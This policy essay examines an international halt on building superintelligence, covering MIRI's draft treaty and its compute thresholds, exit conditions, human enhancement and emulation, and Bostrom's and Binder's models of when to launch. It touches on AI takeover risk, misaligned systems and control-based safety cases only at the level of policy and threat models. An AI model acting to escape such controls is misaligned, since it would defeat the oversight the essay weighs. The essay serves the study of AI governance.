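An agreement can prevent a takeover even if alignment is never solved, as long as nobody builds a superintelligence. Only the first of the five steps in the original argument then has to succeed. Developers don't need to find an alignment method, recognise that it works or use it in time, but they must keep to the agreement for much longer. An agreement with a 4.4% chance of collapsing each year has an 80% chance of lasting five years. For an 80% chance of lasting fifty years, the yearly chance of collapse must be about 0.45%, a tenth as high.

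A halt of this kind has conditions for ending but no end date, so the parties cannot prepare for a known expiry. Yudkowsky and Soares, among its strongest supporters, propose a treaty of unlimited duration, but Bostrom points out that they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, presumably after a very long delay.

### What the draft agreement would stop

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) is a full draft treaty with commentary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and it shows what a halt might involve. The United States and China would lead a coalition and press every other country to join, because the halt fails if anyone keeps going. The treaty would limit the number of operations, the individual calculations that chips perform, used in training.

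| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training a model with more than 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Training with fewer than 10²² operations | Allowed |
| Further training of older models with more than 10²³ operations | Banned |
| Owning a cluster larger than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent | Allowed only in declared facilities open to inspectors |
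| Running existing models, and building narrow AI such as self-driving cars | Allowed |

The upper limit is slightly below the compute that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model, which was near the frontier in 2025. Sixteen H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 that year, would need about a week to reach the lower limit and two years to reach the upper one.

Scher and colleagues would also ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. They think restricting research is normally a bad idea, but better algorithms would otherwise undo the limits on training. If algorithms keep becoming about three times as efficient each year, then in a little over four years 16 chips will do in a week what now takes them two years. Inspectors would rely on interviews and whistleblowers to enforce the ban. It helps that perhaps only thousands or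 tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research.

Scher and colleagues think a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially compared with a race, but might still be too short. Because experts disagree about how hard alignment is, the group would prepare for a long halt and let leaders shorten it if the problem turns out to be easier. They also want time to deal with mass unemployment, misuse of AI and concentrated power. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, had already written that adequate assurance might take decades of dedicated research. Both also worked on the draft, so the two documents reflect one team's judgement, and neither derives it from data on how fast alignment research advances.

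Barnett and Scher propose starting with an "Off Switch", the legal and technical means to stop AI development on demand. Governments that doubt they will ever need a halt could still support building the Off Switch, since its monitoring would also help against terrorism and other threats.

The draft may already need stricter rules. Scher and colleagues wanted a halt before anyone trained AI that could substantially automate AI research, because once such AI existed, governments would have to control how people use models as well as how they train them. METR estimates that AI accounts for most of a doubling in Anthropic's pace, which suggests that developers may be near that point. A government that signed in 2027 might have to restrict models that companies already sell.

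### How a halt could end

Scher and colleagues do not specify the exact conditions for lifting the halt. They suggest requiring alignment research that has been solving problems for years, an established consensus that its methods would work on a superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse. Development could then resume in a globally monitored project. In practice, an international body would probably examine safety cases and decide what may go ahead.

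Ending the halt this way requires a working alignment method and good evidence that it works, but a halt was meant to avoid depending on either. If today's researchers can't produce them, they may not manage it with more years either. Some supporters of a halt therefore want to use the time to create more capable researchers.

The usual proposal for such a halt is to enhance human intelligence. Kokotajlo left this out of Plan S, a brief alternative in *AI 2040* in which governments pause for much longer. In the discussion under the AI Futures Project's announcement, he said he thinks other changes could prepare the world just as well, such as better public debate, widely available lie detectors, or a rule that developers must prove their systems safe. He also said enhancement could backfire. Many of the people now racing at Anthropic and OpenAI are already highly intelligent, and enhanced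 people might just race faster. Brain implants might also make their users slightly insane.

A commenter replied that if everyone's IQ fell by three standard deviations (the gap between an average person and the top one in 740), people would probably never notice the danger of superintelligence, even if they somehow built it. An equal rise might reveal options that nobody can see now. The commenter thinks people may be further from understanding alignment than the ancient Greeks were from landing on the Moon, and would leave the decision about building superintelligence to wiser successors.

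Kokotajlo agreed that such a rise would be a huge change but thought it would take at least 40 years, even if everything moved extremely fast. Most people would want to see the first enhanced children grow up before choosing the same for their own. His worry about racing matters less during a halt, since enhanced people would have to follow the same rules as everyone else. It applies mainly to secret projects and to what happens if the halt collapses.

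A small group might be enough for alignment research. Bostrom says that Yudkowsky and Soares suggest a team of genetically engineered supergeniuses. A contributor to the discussion called kman, who once published an optimistic proposal for editing adults' genes, now thinks that editing adults would need major breakthroughs, but that engineering embryos is quite likely to work within a couple of decades. Another contributor explained that many connections in an adult brain are already fixed, so changing its genes may achieve little.

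Even on the faster route, if the technique takes 20 years to develop and the first children need 25 to become researchers, the halt must last 45 years before they start work. A halt with a 1% chance of collapsing each year has a 64% chance of lasting that long. If the annual chance of collapse is 5%, the chance of lasting 45 years falls to 10%.

Another option is brain emulation, which means running a detailed copy of a person's brain on a computer. An emulation would start with that person's values instead of goals formed in training, and it could think much faster than the original. The commenter who compared humanity to the ancient Greeks suggested emulating a few wise people and trusting them to prevent anyone from building a dangerous superintelligence. Everyone else would then depend on those people staying trustworthy as they gained power and modified themselves. The technology is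 also still far off. The copy must reproduce how neurons behave as well as how they connect. One contributor considers emulation much riskier than most other kinds of enhancement.

### A halt or slow supervised development

Raymond Arnold works at Lightcone Infrastructure, whose staff helped produce *AI 2040*. He and Thomas Larsen have debated whether governments that gain control of AI chips should halt development or, as in Plan A, continue it slowly under supervision.

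Larsen argued that the draft treaty lacks a good exit plan. Arnold replied that the treaty creates an international body that can change the rules once developers present credible safety cases, and that anything more specific would be guesswork and should be left to people who will know more. Larsen answered that if this body starts approving AI development, the world is back in something like Plan A. Larsen would let the body approve systems based on control, which means evidence that safeguards would contain a system even if it were misaligned. Approval on that basis could come much sooner than approval that depends on solving alignment.

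Larsen's stronger objection is that the halt would slow practical safety research on current kinds of AI, which is needed for the halt to end. The draft's limits would still allow some of that research. When Anthropic's AI agents tested ways of reducing deception and other failures in small models, each attempt took about half an hour on one chip. If the chip was similar to an H100, each attempt used less than 1/5,000 of the computation at which a training run would need approval. But researchers could not train a new frontier model to test whether a method still worked, and the research ban might cover a method that also made models more capable.

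Arnold doubts that the two plans differ much in practice. Both require the same difficult first step, bringing the world's AI chips under control, and a halt might then need only two or three more steps. The plans differ mainly in what governments aim for after stopping the race. If governments later choose to build superintelligence, they can still do it slowly. Larsen doesn't think politics is a decisive reason to prefer one plan. A halt might be slightly harder to agree on, but it could also appeal more to people who dislike technology, since Plan A automates much of the economy.

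Larsen worries most that a country or company might pull out at some point in 30 years. Such agreements often broke down in role-playing exercises. Larsen is sympathetic to waiting for enhancement or emulation, but expects years of lead time to raise the chance of success considerably. He thinks only someone who is very sure that current plans are doomed should give up Plan A.

An example shows why. Let r be the chance of a good outcome if developers race, s the chance under slow supervised development and a the chance if people build superintelligence after a long halt. If a halt that collapses leads straight back to a race, halting is better than slow development when its chance of lasting is greater than

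(s − r) / (a − r).

The next table applies this to three invented sets of beliefs. The figures for slow development already include the chance that the agreement to develop slowly fails.

| View of alignment | Race | Slow development | After a long halt | Halt must be this likely to last | Highest yearly chance of collapse over 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly easy | 70% | 95% | 98% | 89% | 0.4% |
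| Hard | 25% | 70% | 95% | 64% | 1.5% |
| Nearly hopeless with current methods | 2% | 10% | 80% | 10% | 7.3% |

Someone with the first set of beliefs should support a halt only if it is extremely reliable, while someone with the last should try one even if it will probably fail, because slow development would probably fail too. Scher and colleagues are much closer to the last view. They call relying on AI systems to solve alignment "an irresponsible gamble".

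The third row also depends on the 80%. If neither enhanced researchers nor emulations could solve alignment, a long halt would barely improve the eventual odds, and only a permanent one would keep people safe.

### What waiting costs

The table includes only the danger from AI, but people would keep dying of other causes during a halt. Bostrom estimates that 170,000 people currently die each day, or about 1.9 billion over 30 years. An aligned superintelligence might have prevented many of these deaths by curing diseases and reversing ageing.

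Bostrom's timing model compares this loss with the danger of an early launch for people alive today. Its life expectancies of 40 and 1,400 years imply a 1 in 40 chance of dying each year before superintelligence and a 1 in 1,400 chance after a successful launch. A failed launch kills everyone. Let P be the chance that a launch would fail now, and k the rate at which research reduces it. These assumptions imply that it is worth waiting as long as

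kP > (1 − P)/40 − 1/1,400.

The left side is how much the risk falls in a year of research. The first term on the right is the chance that someone dies during that year and misses a launch that would have succeeded. The last term is a small credit for the year of ordinary life that waiting provides. Bostrom's results for the best delay include these:

| Yearly reduction in risk | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% | Starting risk 99% |
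|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Never launch |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years | 35.5 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.9 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years |

Long delays are best in more cases if people value distant years of life less than near ones. With a discount of 3% a year and research that cuts the risk by 1% a year, the best delay is 29 years from a starting risk of 50% and 76 years from 80%. If research makes no progress, it is best never to launch at any starting risk of 50% or more in Bostrom's table. But if life after a successful launch would also be twice as good, the best delay falls from 29 years to zero and from 76 years to 27. So someone who expects alignment to be very hard can accept Bostrom's concern for people alive today and still support a halt lasting decades.

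In practice, Bostrom prefers a short pause late in development, which he summarizes as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In a more detailed version of his model, safety research speeds up once researchers have AGI to study, then slows as they run out of easy problems. If AGI is available immediately, research cuts the risk at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, 25% for the next year, 5% for the five years after that, and 2% from then on. The best pause in this scenario is 1.3 years if the starting risk is 50%, and 6.3 years if it is 80% or more. Scher and colleagues would stop development before anyone builds AGI, because they doubt that developers can tell in advance which training run will produce a dangerous system.

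If medicine improved, fewer people would die during a pause, so the best pause would be longer. In the same scenario with a starting risk of 80%, it would rise from 6.3 years to 18 if the yearly chance of dying fell to 1 in 1,400 without superintelligence. The draft treaty would allow narrow AI for medical research, which might bring some of that improvement during a halt.

The largest objection to these results is that they leave out future generations, which Bostrom left for later work. In one version of his model, where the risk starts at 50% or more and research cuts it by 10% a year, it is best to launch when there is still about a 21% chance of killing everyone. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom does not claim that the analysis on its own supports any particular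 policy.

Counting future generations can make the best delay much longer. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs the risk of launching AGI against the other risks to humanity's survival during the wait. Suppose those other risks total 0.1% a year, the launch risk starts at 50%, and only humanity's survival matters. If research cuts the launch risk by 10% a year, the best delay is about 38 years, compared with 9.4 in Bostrom's basic model. If research cuts it by 1% a year, the best delay is about 170 years, whereas in Bostrom's basic model, launching at once is best.

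Those other risks still limit how long it makes sense to wait. If the chance of such a catastrophe is 0.1% a year, it adds up to about 5% over 50 years and 10% over a century. Binder was surprised by how easily it could be rational for humanity to accept a few percent of AI risk. He adds that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept more risk, so the people with the power to end a halt may want to do so long before it is best for everyone.

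A halt could also concentrate power. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that an authoritarian government could abuse a halt's central control of AI chips, its monitoring of training and its tracking of researchers. They think the current path is worse, because one to ten people might control an aligned superintelligence. Barnett and Scher rate the danger of a harmful permanent order, such as a stable global dictatorship, as medium under a halt and high if the US government races for dominance. But supervised development would also avoid that race, and would need many of the same inspections. Compared with supervised development, a halt would add danger mainly by restricting research and keeping the controls in place for decades.

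Bostrom worries that an international ban could become permanent even if people never decided it should, because AI development could not continue anywhere. Weaker enforcement would reduce that danger, but development might then continue in secret or in the countries least willing to cooperate.
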